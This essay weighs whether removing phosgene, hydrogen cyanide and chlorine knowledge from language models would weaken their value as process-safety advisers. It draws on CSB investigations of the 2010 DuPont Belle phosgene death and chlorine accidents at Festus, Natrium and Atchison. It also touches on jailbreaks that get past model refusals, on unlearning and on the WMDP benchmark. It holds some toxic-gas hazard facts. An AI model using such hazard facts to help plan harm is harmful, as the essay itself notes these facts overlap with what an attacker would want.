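# Process-safety knowledge of phosgene, cyanide and chlorine, and what is lost when it is removed from AI models

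## Three toxic industrial chemicals, process safety and knowledge removal

Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide and chlorine are toxic chemicals that ordinary industrial plants make and use every day, and all three have been used as weapons. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, may want to remove detailed knowledge of these substances because it might help someone plan an attack. But a shift supervisor with a leaking valve needs much of the same information, and so does a nurse treating someone who has breathed the gas. The argument that removal would make models worse safety advisers rests on several claims, any of which could be false.

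### The chemicals and their legal status

Phosgene is a colourless gas at room temperature. Chemical companies use it mainly to make isocyanates, the raw material of polyurethane foam, and polycarbonate, a tough clear plastic. Smaller amounts go into pesticides and medicines. Most plants use phosgene where they make it, so the people at greatest risk are usually the workers on site. Both sides used phosgene as a weapon in the First World War, and by most accounts it caused the majority of that war's gas deaths.

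Hydrogen cyanide boils at about 26 °C, so it is a gas on a warm day. Manufacturers use it to make nylon, acrylic plastics and sodium cyanide, which mines use to extract gold. France used hydrogen cyanide on the battlefield in 1916. Nazi Germany murdered prisoners at Auschwitz and other camps with Zyklon B, a pesticide that gave off the gas.

Chlorine is by far the most common of these chemicals. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, and manufacturers need it to make PVC and many other products. Suppliers ship it in rail tank cars and cylinders, so an accident can happen far from any chemical plant. The German army released it at Ypres in April 1915, in the first large gas attack of the First World War. A century later, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) concluded that the Syrian air force had used it in Syria's civil war.

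The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997 that sorts the chemicals it monitors into schedules. Schedule 1 covers nerve agents and other substances with little peaceful use, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists phosgene first in Schedule 3 and hydrogen cyanide third. Both closely fit the criteria in OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018), which include past production, stockpiling or use as a weapon, and large commercial production for permitted purposes. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, a site must file a declaration if it produces more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and inspections apply above 200 tonnes.

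Chlorine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. The convention counts any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted use and keeps it in amounts consistent with that use. A developer who used the schedules to decide what to remove from a model would remove material on phosgene and hydrogen cyanide but miss chlorine. Filtering by purpose instead would require guessing what a reader intends to do with a page on the properties of a gas, which usually cannot be inferred from the page.

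### Process safety and the CSB

Process safety is the engineering and management practice of keeping hazardous chemicals contained. It differs from everyday workplace safety, which deals with accidents such as falls and cuts, so a plant can go years without losing a working day to injury and still be close to a large release.

The central exercise is the process hazard analysis, a team's systematic review of how a process could fail and what would result. Engineers, operators and maintenance staff take the plant one section at a time and ask what would happen if something departed from the design, such as flow stopping, pressure rising or a valve failing to close. For each departure, they record the likely causes, the consequences and the existing safeguards, then decide whether those safeguards are enough. They need facts about the chemical mostly to assess the consequences. A team that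 does not know how much phosgene a person can breathe before injury, or how long symptoms take to appear, cannot tell a minor leak from an emergency.

Other parts of process safety depend much less on chemistry. Mechanical integrity means keeping equipment fit for service by inspecting, repairing and replacing it. In May 2026 a storage tank at the Nippon Dynawave paper mill in Longview, Washington, burst and released about 900,000 gallons of hot caustic liquid, killing 11 employees. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) published interim findings in *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Update on Investigation* (2026). Ten months before the failure, an inspection contractor had found parts of the steel shell thinner than the calculated safe minimum and reported that the tank was "[n]ot fit for continued service" unless the mill repaired it. Two later inspections found the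 same problem, and the tank stayed in use. The case is a caution against expecting too much from better advice, since the mill already had the contractor's warning in writing.

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Plants investigate near misses because the same weakness may cause several harmless incidents before it kills someone. A weakness can also go unnoticed because, by luck, nothing goes wrong. Raby (2026), in *Federal safety agency issues final report into 2025 blast that killed 2*, describes the CSB's findings on an explosion at U.S. Steel's Clairton plant in Pennsylvania. For at least three years, workers there had used pressurised water to clean gas valves, with no written procedure for doing it safely. In August 2025, a cast-iron valve more than 70 years old ruptured during the job.

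Clairton also shows how the CSB differs from a regulator. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace rules, issued 10 citations and fined the company $118,214. The CSB recommended that U.S. Steel write a procedure, and that the cleaning contractor write its own and train its workers. It cannot fine anyone. Congress created the board in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, and its influence comes from explaining accidents in public and pressing companies, industry bodies, unions and regulators to act on what it finds. By early December 2026 CSB figures showed 1,061 recommendations, of which the board had closed 932. (Closed does not always mean adopted, because the board also closes some that a recipient has declined.)

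The board's future is in doubt. CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027* records that the President proposed no funding for it. Sherwood (2026), in *Trump budget would eliminate agency investigating Longview chemical disaster*, quotes the White House budget office, which calls the CSB unconstitutional as an independent agency and redundant given OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency. CSB staff respond that no other federal agency investigates chemical disasters. Congress has so far supported the board, giving it $14 million for fiscal 2026. The Office of Rep. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, in *Gluesenkamp Perez Urges Senate to Fund the Independent Watchdog Chemical Safety Board* (2026), reported that the House draft for 2027 kept that sum. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the bill that funds the agency.

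A shortage of members may constrain the board more than money does. The law provides for five members, and the board has two. AIHA's *Lack of Full Board Presents Operational Challenges for CSB* (2026), from the professional association for industrial hygienists, summarises an inspector general's warning that if one of them left, the remaining member could approve the budget but not investigation reports or safety recommendations. Both members' terms end in February 2027, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026). This matters for language models because CSB reports are free, public and very detailed, and most large models have probably learned from them. A crude filter for text about phosgene would remove these reports.

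### What it means to remove knowledge from a model

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. What it learns is spread over billions of numerical weights, so a developer can't simply delete an entry for phosgene. Knowledge removal is any method meant to leave a model without certain knowledge, and a developer can attempt it before or after training. Data filtering removes the chosen material from the training data before training. Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge.

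The unlearning methods discussed here use two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the developer wants to erase, and the method adjusts the weights until the model processes those texts as if it had never learned the subject. The retain set contains text that the developer wants to leave unaffected, and the method penalises any change in how the model processes it. What the model loses depends heavily on what goes into each set. If the forget set includes passages on how chlorine behaves in air and the retain set doesn't cover the subject, the method does not protect what a waterworks operator would need to know about a leaking cylinder. The unintended loss of benign knowledge is called collateral loss.

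Refusal training, unlike knowledge removal, teaches a model to decline harmful requests while leaving the knowledge in its weights. The two can look alike in everyday use, since neither model gives the dangerous answer, but they differ on legitimate questions that draw on the same facts. A model with refusal training can, at least in principle, decline to help with an attack and still explain what to do about a leak, whereas a model without the facts can't help with either.

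Researchers usually measure removal with WMDP, a public benchmark of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, cyber and chemical weapons (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). The questions cover material closely related to hazardous information but leave out the most sensitive parts. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would need, but a high score does not prove that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the separate facts.

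### The security case for removal

Refusal training is unreliable because users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's refusals, and one success is enough to obtain hazardous information. Li and colleagues' main reason for unlearning is that even a jailbroken model cannot supply hazardous knowledge it no longer has. This reason is stronger for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can train the refusals away in private, with no company watching the conversation.

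The risk can be real even if the model doesn't give an attacker a complete recipe. In *General purpose models for the chemical sciences*, a review of AI in chemistry, Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues (2025) argue that even a small reduction in the technical barriers could multiply what malicious people can do. They also give the main counterargument, that would-be attackers still lack equipment, regulated ingredients and the practical skill that chemists learn at the bench. That counterargument gets weaker as models improve. When the review came out in September 2025, several model generations ago, it already noted that one OpenAI system had shown modest gains in troubleshooting and in conveying practical skill.

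The case for removal is serious, but it assumes that removal works and that a capable model cannot work out the missing facts from the chemistry it still has or look them up online. Li and colleagues unlearned biological and cyber knowledge but used the chemical questions only for measurement, because they were less sure that the benefit of unlearning chemistry would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

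### The argument against removal, in four premises

The claim that removal would make models worse safety advisers depends on all of the following:

1. Good safety advice about these chemicals needs detailed hazard facts.
2. Language models are useful safety advisers, or could be.
3. Removing knowledge that might help an attacker also takes out the facts that safety advice needs.
4. Nothing else makes up for the loss.

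Even if all four claims are true, they show only that removal has a downside. Someone who accepts them could still favour removal because they think preventing one attack justifies a good deal of worse advice.

The evidence on how much detail good safety advice needs comes from accident investigations and safety manuals. Investigators can trace which piece of information was missing and who lacked it, as the CSB did after a worker at DuPont's plant in Belle, West Virginia, died from phosgene exposure in 2010. Hindsight makes investigations weaker evidence, because almost any missing fact looks decisive after someone has died. Manuals help correct for this because their writers had to decide in advance what a worker or doctor would need to know.

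Researchers can test directly whether models are useful advisers by asking them safety questions and grading the answers. A poor score from 2023 is weak evidence about a model from late 2026. Reliability matters as much as knowledge. Alampara and colleagues warn that models can invent safety protocols, and that a student may be unable to tell an invented one from a real one. If people cannot trust a model's safety advice, there is little reason to preserve it. But removing knowledge might make the advice even less reliable, if models fill the gaps with confident guesses.

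The argument for removal is probably weakest where dangerous facts and safety facts overlap. Its defenders do not propose to erase safety knowledge. Li and colleagues wrote mainly offensive questions for WMDP because unlearning defensive knowledge could block beneficial uses. But their account of what a chemical attacker would need includes a compound's vapour pressure, solubility and density, and the ways it harms the body. A safety data sheet, the standard document that accompanies an industrial chemical, covers the same ground. Alampara and colleagues see a similar difficulty in defining dangerous chemical knowledge at all, since a harmless-seeming product like bleach becomes hazardous in the wrong combination. The safety warning on the bottle describes that same hazard. Comparing models with and without removal on benign questions close to the target would show how far real methods can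 separate the two kinds of knowledge. Because Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their unlearning, some of the evidence has to come by analogy from biology and computer security.

A plant could supply its own safety data sheets and emergency procedures with the question, which might largely replace the knowledge removed from the model. Experiments that give models documents after removal can test this, but an attacker with the right documents could use the same method. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public the unlearned model and approved professionals the full one. That might work well for a large chemical company, but a small waterworks responding to a chlorine alarm at night would have only the public version if nobody on shift had applied for access.

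## The investigation of the 2010 phosgene death at DuPont Belle

On Saturday 23 January 2010, a hose full of phosgene burst at DuPont's chemical plant in Belle, West Virginia, and sprayed the worker in front of it. He died in a Charleston hospital the next evening. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigated for 20 months and approved its final report by four votes to one (*CSB Votes to Approve Final Report on Three Accidents at DuPont Belle*, 2011). The case is a good test of whether safety work needs detailed hazard facts, because the investigators obtained internal DuPont documents going back to the 1980s. Readers can compare what the company's experts knew about phosgene hoses with what the workers on shift knew.

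The plant makes specialty chemicals on a site of more than 700 acres beside the Kanawha River. It used phosgene but did not produce it. The phosgene came in one-ton cylinders, which operators kept in a shed and connected to the process with flexible hoses.

The phosgene release was the third accident in 33 hours. On 22 January an alarm led operators to a leak of methyl chloride, a toxic and extremely flammable gas. The leak had gone unnoticed for five days and released 2,000 pounds. The next morning workers found a leak in a pipe carrying oleum, a fuming form of sulfuric acid. *Public Comments on Draft Investigation Report* (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2011) includes a letter from the American Chemistry Council, the US industry's trade association, which argued that the accidents had only their timing in common and asked the board to drop the first two from its report. The board kept all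 three. The methyl chloride leak had little to do with chemistry. An alarm had sounded when it began, but operators took that alarm for a nuisance because it had given so many false readings, and knowing more about methyl chloride would not have made them trust it.

### How the hose failed

The hose had an inner tube of PTFE (Teflon), which carried the phosgene, and a jacket of braided stainless steel wire, which gave the tube its strength. The CSB's draft described the hose as steel lined with Teflon, and a regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency corrected the description. A lined steel pipe has a solid metal wall around the plastic, but in the Belle hose only the plastic kept the gas in, and phosgene can pass through it.

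PTFE resists attack by almost every chemical, but small molecules can pass through it even when it has no hole. According to the CSB's final report, phosgene seeped through the tube and collected under an adhesive tag on the outside of the hose. Phosgene reacts with moisture to form hydrochloric acid, and chlorides are particularly corrosive to stainless steel, so the wires under the tag corroded.

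Whoever chose the hose needed to know both that phosgene passes through PTFE and that it attacks stainless steel once it meets moisture. Neither fact alone is enough to show that the hose will weaken from the outside. PTFE-lined hoses are common enough in compressed gas service that the Compressed Gas Association, an industry body, publishes a standard for them, and steel holds dry phosgene well.

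Operators had closed the valves at both ends of the hose while it still held liquid phosgene. The damaged braid might have lasted longer if the hose had been empty. Liquids expand as they warm and barely compress, so a trapped liquid pushes very hard on its container as it warms. In a rigid pipe with no gas space, the pressure rise per degree of warming is roughly the liquid's coefficient of thermal expansion divided by its compressibility, which is around ten atmospheres per degree for many organic liquids. A hose can stretch a little, which relieves some of the pressure, but corrosion had weakened the braid, and it gave way. To prevent this, operators must empty a liquid-filled line before they close it at both ends, or engineers must fit it with a relief valve.

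Mark George, who commented on the draft, thought the CSB had the emphasis wrong. He argued that the trapped liquid would have burst the hose "corroded or otherwise", and was surprised that the line had no relief valve. If he was right, the choice of metal and the age of the hose had little to do with the death. His argument works best for a rigid pipe. A hose can stretch, and a sound braid can take more pressure than a corroded one, so the corrosion probably affected when the hose failed, and perhaps whether it failed at all. A similar hose had nearly failed a few hours earlier, which suggests that the hoses were in poor condition. The CSB clarified its account of thermal expansion in response to the comments, but still faulted the hose.

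### The chances to prevent it

In 1987, a DuPont expert had recommended using hoses made of Monel, a nickel-copper alloy that resists corrosion, and expected them to last much longer than three months. They would cost more to buy, but the expert wrote that costs would be lower "in the long run and safety will also be improved." The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Belle never used one. The information relevant to this decision, that phosgene corrodes steel-braided hoses from the outside, was therefore available inside the company 23 years before the accident. George pointed out in the plant's defence that Monel is more prone to fatigue, and that steel hoses might be about as safe if the plant changed them often enough. That is reasonable, but safety would then depend on the replacement schedule.

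The hose that burst had been in service for seven months, although the schedule called for a new one at least every 30 days. Belle relied on maintenance software to prompt the work, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that the software did not automatically order the replacement and that the plant had no backup. Terry Sigler, a retired mechanic who was on shift that day, wrote to the CSB that too few mechanics had the training or permission to change phosgene hoses. He also wrote that the software kept scheduling finished jobs, so even experienced staff stopped trusting it. Sigler was only one critical former employee, but the hose's age is consistent with his account.

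The 30-day limit on the hose reflected how quickly phosgene could damage its braid, so a hose six months overdue was much more serious than a late oil change. But there is no sign that anybody weighed the risk and chose to keep the old hose. The plant lost track of it, and chemical knowledge alone does not prevent that.

On the morning of the accident, workers found another phosgene hose close to failure, but nobody told managers in time. The CSB's draft suggested that a way to report near misses to supervisors at weekends might have prompted an investigation before the fatal release. George did not believe that operators at a DuPont plant lacked a way to report a safety concern on a Saturday. He may be right about the formal channels, but nobody acted on the warning. A worker who understood why the first hose had weakened would have had reason to suspect the other one and keep people away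 from it. This is one missed chance where knowledge of the hazard could plausibly have saved the man's life, because the person who needed it was in the shed a few hours before the release.

Belle had also carried out process hazard analyses of the unit, but they overlooked the possibility of liquid trapped in the hoses. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* on its main proposal to OSHA, OSHA later pointed out that the plant's written procedure told operators to clear liquid phosgene from the piping when they switched cylinders. Yet the CSB's draft found that none of the unit's procedures warned against shutting liquid in. Both can be true, because a procedure can include a step without giving the reason for it. An operator in a hurry may treat clearing the line as housekeeping if he hasn't been told that a full line can burst.

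George found it "not credible" that operators in a chemical plant were unaware of thermal expansion. Most of them probably knew that liquids expand when heated but missed that this applies to liquid trapped in a short hose between two closed valves, which is harder to notice.

In the 1980s DuPont considered putting the phosgene area inside a building and venting it through a scrubber, which destroys the gas before the air leaves. Its analysis concluded that this was the safest option for workers and the public. In 1988 an employee wrote that the business might be able to afford the $2 million, but asked whether it should spend that on something with "such a small impact on safety" that would set a precedent for every highly toxic material. DuPont did not build the enclosure, and a process hazard analysis in 2004 recommended one again, with a deadline of December 2005. Management extended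 the deadline four times, and the enclosure still did not exist in January 2010.

A burst hose can release a dangerous amount of phosgene faster than someone beside it can put on a mask. DuPont's analysts clearly understood this danger, since they judged the enclosure safest, but they disagreed about whether the extra safety was worth the money.

An enclosure alone might not have saved the worker, because workers still have to go inside. George noted that, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB), operators at DuPont's plant in Mobile, Alabama, entered the phosgene area with hard hats, safety glasses and dosimeters (badges that record exposure), but no air supply. The CSB's investigators concluded that an enclosure and scrubber would have prevented any injury if the Belle plant had also required breathing equipment for anyone going in.

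Wallace Fu, who had worked at a Parke-Davis drug plant in Holland, Michigan, described such a system to the board. In the late 1980s Parke-Davis built an isolated concrete shed for its phosgene cylinders, with redundant detectors. Operators wore self-contained breathing apparatus, waited until instruments showed no phosgene before entering, and worked the valves through gloves fixed in a clear wall. Fu reported no exposures or injuries during manufacturing. He was speaking from memory and nobody checked his account, but if roughly accurate, it means Parke-Davis was using most of these precautions two decades before the death at Belle.

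### Detection and the emergency response

The phosgene analysers at Belle could not read above 1 ppm. They could show that the air had exceeded the workplace limit, but they would give the same reading for a modest leak and a lethal one. Since harm from phosgene depends on both concentration and exposure time, responders could not use those readings to estimate how much anyone had inhaled. Whoever specified the instruments needed to know which concentrations matter in an emergency, as well as the much lower ones that matter during an ordinary shift.

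There was also no local alarm to warn a person approaching the cylinders. George complained that the draft was unclear about whether the alarms were out of service or had failed to sound. The Environmental Protection Agency's regional office wanted the CSB to recommend alarms that people could see and hear near the hazard, not only in the control room. A person needs little chemistry to understand why a local alarm matters, beyond knowing that phosgene can injure someone before they notice it.

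One worker close to the danger did smell the gas but did not know the smell of phosgene. Safety guidance usually compares it to freshly cut hay, which is easy to dismiss at a plant that handles many chemicals. Smell is a poor substitute for a detector, but if the worker had recognised it, they would have known to leave and report a leak.

Communication with outside responders went wrong for a different reason. A guard at the plant gate told the emergency dispatcher that there had been no release. The guard needed to know what had happened in the shed, which chemical was involved, and that someone had inhaled it. No manual could have supplied that information. Sigler added that the plant had too few responders of its own and that the site's answer was for teams to call if they needed help, "which is hard to do in the middle of an incident."

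The clearest case of hazard information changing a decision occurred at the hospital. A person who has inhaled a fatal amount of phosgene can look well for hours before the lungs fill with fluid. The physician treating the worker considered sending him home, but kept him under observation after reading the treatment protocol for phosgene. The worker still died, but he was in medical care when he became seriously ill. The episode also shows that documents can make up for missing knowledge, since the physician did not need to remember phosgene's delayed effects when he had the protocol to hand.

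### Experience lost to retirement

The CSB's final report also cites retirements as evidence that Belle had lost knowledge. Eighty-five people had retired with a combined 2,572 years of service, or about 30 years each. Someone with 30 years on the site may remember an old leak, or why a procedure includes a step that now looks pointless. If experienced operators passed on the reason for clearing phosgene lines in conversation, it could have been lost without any change to the written procedure.

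Sigler worried about the same thing. He told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board that the plant was gaining younger and less experienced operators and mechanics, and that it needed supervisors who would listen to the older ones. But total years of service is a crude measure of knowledge. It doesn't show which facts the plant lost when people retired, or whether any of the retirees knew about the weakness in the hoses. Many of them were presumably still at work for much of the time between the 1987 recommendation and the accident, yet the plant kept its steel-braided hoses and operated without an enclosure.

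### What became of the recommendations

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board issued 14 recommendations. It had closed 13 of them by May 2026, according to its public list, *Recommendations*. In the remaining one, the board asks OSHA to require plants to follow good industry practice for highly toxic gases.

A U.S. Chemical Safety Board *Recommendations Status Change Summary* describes how DuPont acted on the two main physical lessons of the accident. The company revised its internal phosgene manual, banning hoses with permeable cores from phosgene service, and reissued it in March 2012 to every site that handled the gas. It also trained operations staff at its US phosgene sites, in a course that covered the danger of thermal expansion in piping.

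The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) reports that the company dealt with the confusion at the gate by creating a new position. From March 2012, a trained supervisor was on duty at all hours to coordinate with ambulance crews and other outside responders. The board also recommended that Belle let employees report near misses anonymously, run that reporting system at nights and weekends, and add a backup to its maintenance software. The American Chemistry Council objected that the backup was redundant. It wanted the software changed instead, so that work orders were issued automatically and could not be deleted by accident.

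DuPont also reduced the hazard itself by ending phosgene use at Belle in 2011. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2015) on the remaining delivery systems records that the Mobile plant stopped using phosgene at the end of 2014. That removed the risk of a phosgene release there, regardless of how well the staff understood it.

The American Chemistry Council's Phosgene Panel, whose members account for more than 95 percent of US phosgene production, publishes guidelines on safe practice. According to a U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) *Recommendations Status Change Summary*, the guidelines already stated that phosgene permeates PTFE and can corrode steel, but did not warn against using PTFE hoses braided with steel. An engineer could have worked out the danger from the text, but one in a hurry could have read the relevant section and still ordered the wrong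 hose. In August 2016, nearly five years after the final report, the panel told the CSB that it had revised the guidelines.

OSHA rejected the board's most ambitious proposal. The board had asked it to update its compressed gas standard, which still relied on a 1965 industry pamphlet, and to require enclosures, ventilation, automatic shutdown valves and gas detection for toxic gases in cylinders. The American Chemistry Council supported adding such protections but wanted OSHA to write its own text rather than adopt the fire code the board preferred. OSHA replied in 2012 that the board had shown no causal link between the accident and the proposed rule. But it agreed that year to issue a memorandum on good practice for highly toxic gases, which would discuss the Belle accident and its causes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2015) makes closing the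 recommendation conditional on OSHA publishing this guidance. More than 14 years after OSHA agreed, the board still listed the recommendation as open.

DuPont's reforms did not prevent its next disaster. In March 2012, teams of outside consultants and staff from other sites audited its two remaining US phosgene plants, and the company finished acting on the findings by October 2014, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2015) on company-wide phosgene policy. The following month, a release of methyl mercaptan, another toxic gas, killed four workers at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, according to the *CSB Releases Final Report into Fatal 2014 Incident at DuPont La Porte* (2019). La Porte did not handle phosgene, but some of its problems resembled those at Belle. The CSB asked the company to assess whether La Porte's high-hazard areas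 needed detectors and alarms and to set out how staff should report emergencies. Better knowledge of phosgene could not fix these weaknesses, because they applied to every toxic gas on DuPont's sites.

### The objection that DuPont already knew

OSHA's reply to the CSB contains a serious objection to using Belle as evidence for the value of hazard knowledge. OSHA pointed out that the hose material violated DuPont's own rules, that the plant missed its own replacement schedule, and that operators did not clear the line as their procedure required. On this view, the worker would have been safe if Belle had followed its existing instructions, and an adviser with perfect knowledge of phosgene would have told the company what it had already written down.

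The root causes in the CSB's final report mostly support this. One was maintenance software that people could change without review and that had no backup. Another was a near-miss system too weak to get news of the failing hose to managers, and a third was the lack of a reliable way to tell emergency services what had happened. Only one was about understanding phosgene. The CSB found that DuPont's training did not make operators aware of the danger of trapped liquid in transfer hoses. Only two of the 14 recommendations specifically call for teaching or writing down a hazard fact about phosgene. Johnnie Banks, who led the investigation, said warning events preceded each of the three accidents. DuPont had investigated those events and ordered corrective action, but this did not stop the accidents from recurring.

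The statement that "DuPont knew" leaves out who knew. The expert who recommended Monel in 1987 did, and so did the people who wrote the industry guidelines, but there is no evidence that the operators on duty in January 2010 had read the recommendation or the guidelines. In large companies, people in one office routinely need knowledge held in another, and a good adviser could help by bringing it to the right person in a usable form. The industry guidelines show why the form matters, since they contained both relevant facts about the hose but no instruction to avoid it. The plant's procedure included an instruction to clear the line but no warning about what would happen otherwise.

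The case that hazard knowledge would have helped is strongest where someone faced a choice and lacked a specific fact. This is clearest for the physician, but it also applies to the worker who smelled the gas and perhaps to the workers who found the failing hose that morning. The case is much weaker for the postponed enclosure and the missed hose changes, where people either understood the danger well enough or never made a deliberate decision. A language model could have explained the 30-day limit to anyone who asked, but nobody at Belle seems to have known there was a reason to ask about it.

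Some of these facts are also more likely than others to be lost when knowledge is removed from a model. Thermal expansion is general physics, so a model without detailed knowledge of phosgene could probably still warn a hazard analysis team about liquid between two closed valves. The movement of phosgene through PTFE is much more specific, and a model might lose it if the developer removed technical writing about phosgene without separating material on hoses from material on weapons. The delay before symptoms appear seems most at risk, because it concerns how phosgene harms the body, and an attacker could want to know it as much as the physician did. A protocol like the one used to correct the physician could help make up for the loss, but only at hospitals that have the document and think to open it.

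One accident cannot show how often missing facts cause harm, and even at Belle, where investigators had internal documents and witnesses, the causal claims were hard to establish. In 2019 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board accepted OSHA's argument and closed the recommendation on the compressed gas standard. The board still believed that the proposed protections could have prevented the worker's exposure, but conceded that its report had not said so. In its 2011 announcement, however, investigators had concluded that an enclosure, a scrubber and breathing equipment would have prevented any injury. The proposed rule did not include the breathing equipment, which may explain part of the difference. If the board could not show from its own report that an enclosure rule would have protected the worker, claims that one more fact would have saved him deserve at least as much caution.

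In addition, the CSB studies only accidents. At another plant, an operator may have known that trapped phosgene can burst a hose and cleared the line before closing the valves. No one would have died and the CSB would not have investigated, so we can't tell from the Belle investigation how common such cases are.

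## Investigations of chlorine, cyanide and methyl isocyanate accidents

Eight years before the phosgene hose burst at Belle, a chlorine hose in Missouri failed for almost the same reason. Federal investigators published the explanation in 2003, so whoever bought hoses for Belle could have read it. Other investigations help show whether missing facts and poor management also combined in other accidents, as they did at Belle.

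### The wrong hose at Festus

At a DPC Enterprises plant near Festus, Missouri, 12 employees moved liquid chlorine from 90-ton rail cars into cylinders and one-ton containers. On the morning of 14 August 2002, a one-inch hose burst at a rail car, and 48,000 pounds of chlorine escaped over nearly three hours. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chlorine Release* (2003), 63 people from the surrounding community sought medical evaluation and the hospital kept three overnight. The harm could have been much worse, because about 200 people lived in a mobile home park next to the plant, but most were at work and the wind carried most of the gas the other way.

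DPC had correctly specified a hose with a Teflon tube inside a braid of Hastelloy C-276, a nickel alloy that resists wet chlorine. The braid on the burst hose was stainless steel. As at Belle, the chemical seeped through the Teflon and corroded the steel. The hose failed after 59 days, though DPC usually kept these hoses for two years. The two metals look identical, and the paperwork from the supplier, Branham Corporation, listed Hastelloy for every hose in the order. An X-ray test would have told them apart, but neither company had a procedure for checking the metal before the hose went into use.

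The other hoses at the same station showed no corrosion, and the one investigators tested had a Hastelloy braid. This is good evidence that the metal caused the failure, but weaker evidence that a lack of knowledge did, because the people who wrote DPC's specification clearly knew which metal to ask for. A well-informed adviser might have suggested testing each hose on arrival, but could not have known that this one had the wrong braid.

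Ignorance of chlorine's properties also made the release worse after the hose burst. The operations manager pressed the emergency button on his way out, but four of the station's five automatic shutdown valves failed to close completely. Corrosion had left deposits around their moving parts. The two valves that investigators tested needed more than 40 foot-pounds of torque to close, but their actuators could supply only 5. Steel pipe normally holds dry chlorine well because the two react to form a protective layer on the metal, but even a little water destroys that layer.

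The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that workers did not fully understand why the system had to stay dry, and considered this critical to the accident. DPC had trained them in how and when to inspect equipment, but not in what corrosion could lead to. They pressed the shutdown button at the end of every working day, but the procedure did not include checking the indicators that showed whether the valves had closed. Workers who knew that moisture could jam the valves would have had a reason to check. A pamphlet from the Chlorine Institute, the trade association that DPC relied on for good practice, also specified materials for pipes and hoses without explaining how moisture gets in or what it does once inside.

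The emergency team needed a diagram of this plant's pipes more than they needed knowledge of chemistry. Two responders climbed the tank car and closed the valve feeding the burst hose, but the chlorine kept coming. It was flowing out of a second valve, past a shutdown valve stuck partly open, and through the plant's pipework back to the break. The release stopped only when they closed the second valve as well.

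Much of the emergency planning also failed in ordinary ways. DPC kept its breathing apparatus in a building that filled with gas. The company had no siren, so responders drove through the neighbourhood with a loudspeaker and then knocked on doors, which took more than an hour. Residents and local officials told investigators that DPC had promised a warning system after a smaller release in 1999. The officer who was to call out the county's volunteer hazardous materials team was stuck in traffic for 15 minutes.

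The need for hazard knowledge was clearest during the cleanup. Chlorine and water had frozen into a solid mass under the hose. Three workers in suits that did not fully enclose them covered the mass with lime and tried to put it into drums. It still held liquid chlorine, which turned to gas in the warm air, and all three suffered numbness and skin irritation. Nobody had written a plan or reviewed the hazards first. The leak was over by then and there was time to ask for advice, so a competent safety adviser could plausibly have prevented these injuries.

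The board made 24 recommendations. It asked DPC to verify the metal in its hoses, confirm that the shutdown valves closed, and run emergency drills with local authorities. It also asked the industry to mark hoses so that buyers could tell the metals apart. Only two recommendations dealt directly with moisture. One was to DPC, and the other asked the Chlorine Institute to write down how to prevent moisture and how it can affect emergency valves.

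### The cracked tank car at Natrium

On 27 August 2016, a rail tank car ruptured at Axiall's Natrium plant near New Martinsville, West Virginia, shortly after workers had filled it with chlorine. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2019) reported that 178,400 pounds escaped through a 42-inch crack in the shell in two and a half hours. That is nearly four times the Festus release and close to the full load of a 90-ton car. Eight injuries were reported.

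The relevant facts here were about steel. A small crack can grow slowly for years, but once it reaches a critical size it can run through the metal almost instantly. Inspectors therefore need to know where cracks tend to start, how big a crack can safely be and how often to look. The NTSB asked the federal regulator to give tank-car owners guidance on these points. It also asked for tougher steel in cars that carry gases poisonous to inhale, and for a ban on using cars made of "nonnormalized" steel, which has not been heat-treated to make it less brittle. Its other two recommendations covered heat treatment after welding and cracks at the welds of cradle pads, the plates between the tank and its supports.

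Chlorine tank cars need a higher standard than cars carrying vegetable oil because chlorine is toxic. But an engineer can find and assess a crack without knowing how chlorine damages the lungs. A model without knowledge of chlorine's toxicity could probably still help with most of this work, so the Natrium accident is weak evidence against removing that knowledge.

### Acid in the bleach tank at Atchison

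On 21 October 2016, a driver from Harcros Chemicals was delivering sulfuric acid to MGPI Processing, which makes distilled spirits and wheat starch in Atchison, Kansas. He connected his hose to the pipe for sodium hypochlorite, a concentrated form of bleach, and about 4,000 gallons of acid flowed into the hypochlorite tank. The two chemicals reacted to form a greenish-yellow cloud containing chlorine, which drifted towards the town. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Key Lessons for Preventing Inadvertent Mixing During Chemical Unloading Operations* (2017) reports that more than 140 people sought medical attention and six were admitted to hospital.

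The warning on a bleach bottle describes this hazard, so a developer could not remove knowledge of the hazard from a model and keep the warning. Removing both would do very little for security, since anyone can read the bottle.

But ignorance of the reaction does not seem to have caused the accident. The driver believed he was filling the acid tank. An MGPI operator had unlocked the acid pipe for him and gone back indoors before he connected the hose. The cap on the hypochlorite pipe should have been locked, but it was missing a metal ring, so the padlock could not secure it. The driver connected the hose to the first unlocked pipe he saw. The operator told investigators that he had pointed out the right pipe, but the driver denied this. The driver had made six acid deliveries there in the previous year, and no Harcros driver had ever delivered hypochlorite to the site, so he had little reason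 to consider what else the pipes might carry.

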